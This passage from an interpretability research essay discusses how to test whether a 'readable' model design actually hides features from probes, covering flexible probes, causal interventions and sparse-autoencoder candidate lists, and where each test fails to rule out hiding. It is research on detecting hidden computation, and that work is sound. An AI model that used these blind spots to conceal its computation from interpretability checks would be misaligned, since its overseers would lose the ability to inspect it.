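Testing a probe on shuffled labels can show whether it memorises, but not whether it computes the feature itself. Suppose a model represents A and B separately. A small neural network used as a probe could easily learn to detect when exactly one of them is present, even if the model never computes this. The shuffled-label test would not catch the problem, because the rule is simple and applies to new examples.

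A flexible probe could make loss look like hiding, because it can compute a combination that the model itself does not. An ordinary model might compute "exactly one of A and B" and store it on its own axis, while the readable model keeps only A and B. A linear probe for the combination would then fail on the readable model, but a flexible one would succeed. The swap helps, because the model's answers should stop depending on the combination if the model has lost it. But they would still depend on it if the readable model computed it in a later layer, so the researcher should repeat the linear probe on every later layer. If the probe succeeds one or two layers later, the readable design has only delayed the feature.

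A more ambitious test would locate the feature with a flexible function and intervene on it directly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* why success on such a test proves little. They learn a reversible function that turns an activation into new coordinates, swap some of these coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back, and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. With flexible functions, they got a perfect score on randomly initialised language models for an algorithm that works out which of two people's names comes next. They also prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the function is unrestricted.

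Linear functions do not have this problem, but they cannot find a hidden feature. The researchers also found that simpler functions were enough for a perfect score as training progressed. One compromise could therefore be to measure the simplest function that works in the readable model, its ordinary twin and an untrained copy. A hidden feature should need a more complex function in the readable model than in its twin, but a simpler one than in the untrained copy.

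### No one has the full list

All of these tests start from a property somebody has thought of. Hidden features may be ones nobody would think to look for, so a test on 100 familiar properties could miss them all.

A researcher could get a longer list of properties by training a sparse autoencoder on the ordinary model and treating each latent's activity as a property to look for in the readable model. This would give thousands of candidates without anyone having to name them. Each would be easy to read in the ordinary model, because an autoencoder's encoder computes little more than a weighted sum and a threshold. The researcher would then compare the share of these latents that need a flexible probe in the readable model with the share that need one in a second ordinary model.

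Such a list would contain mistakes and vary between training runs. A researcher could keep only latents that recur across runs or in larger dictionaries, but this would favour common features and still miss rare ones.

The test is therefore better at finding hiding than at ruling it out. If the gap clearly widened for even one feature, in several pairs of models, that would show that a design can hide features. If every feature on the list stayed as readable as before, the design could still have hidden one that the ordinary model's autoencoder never learned.
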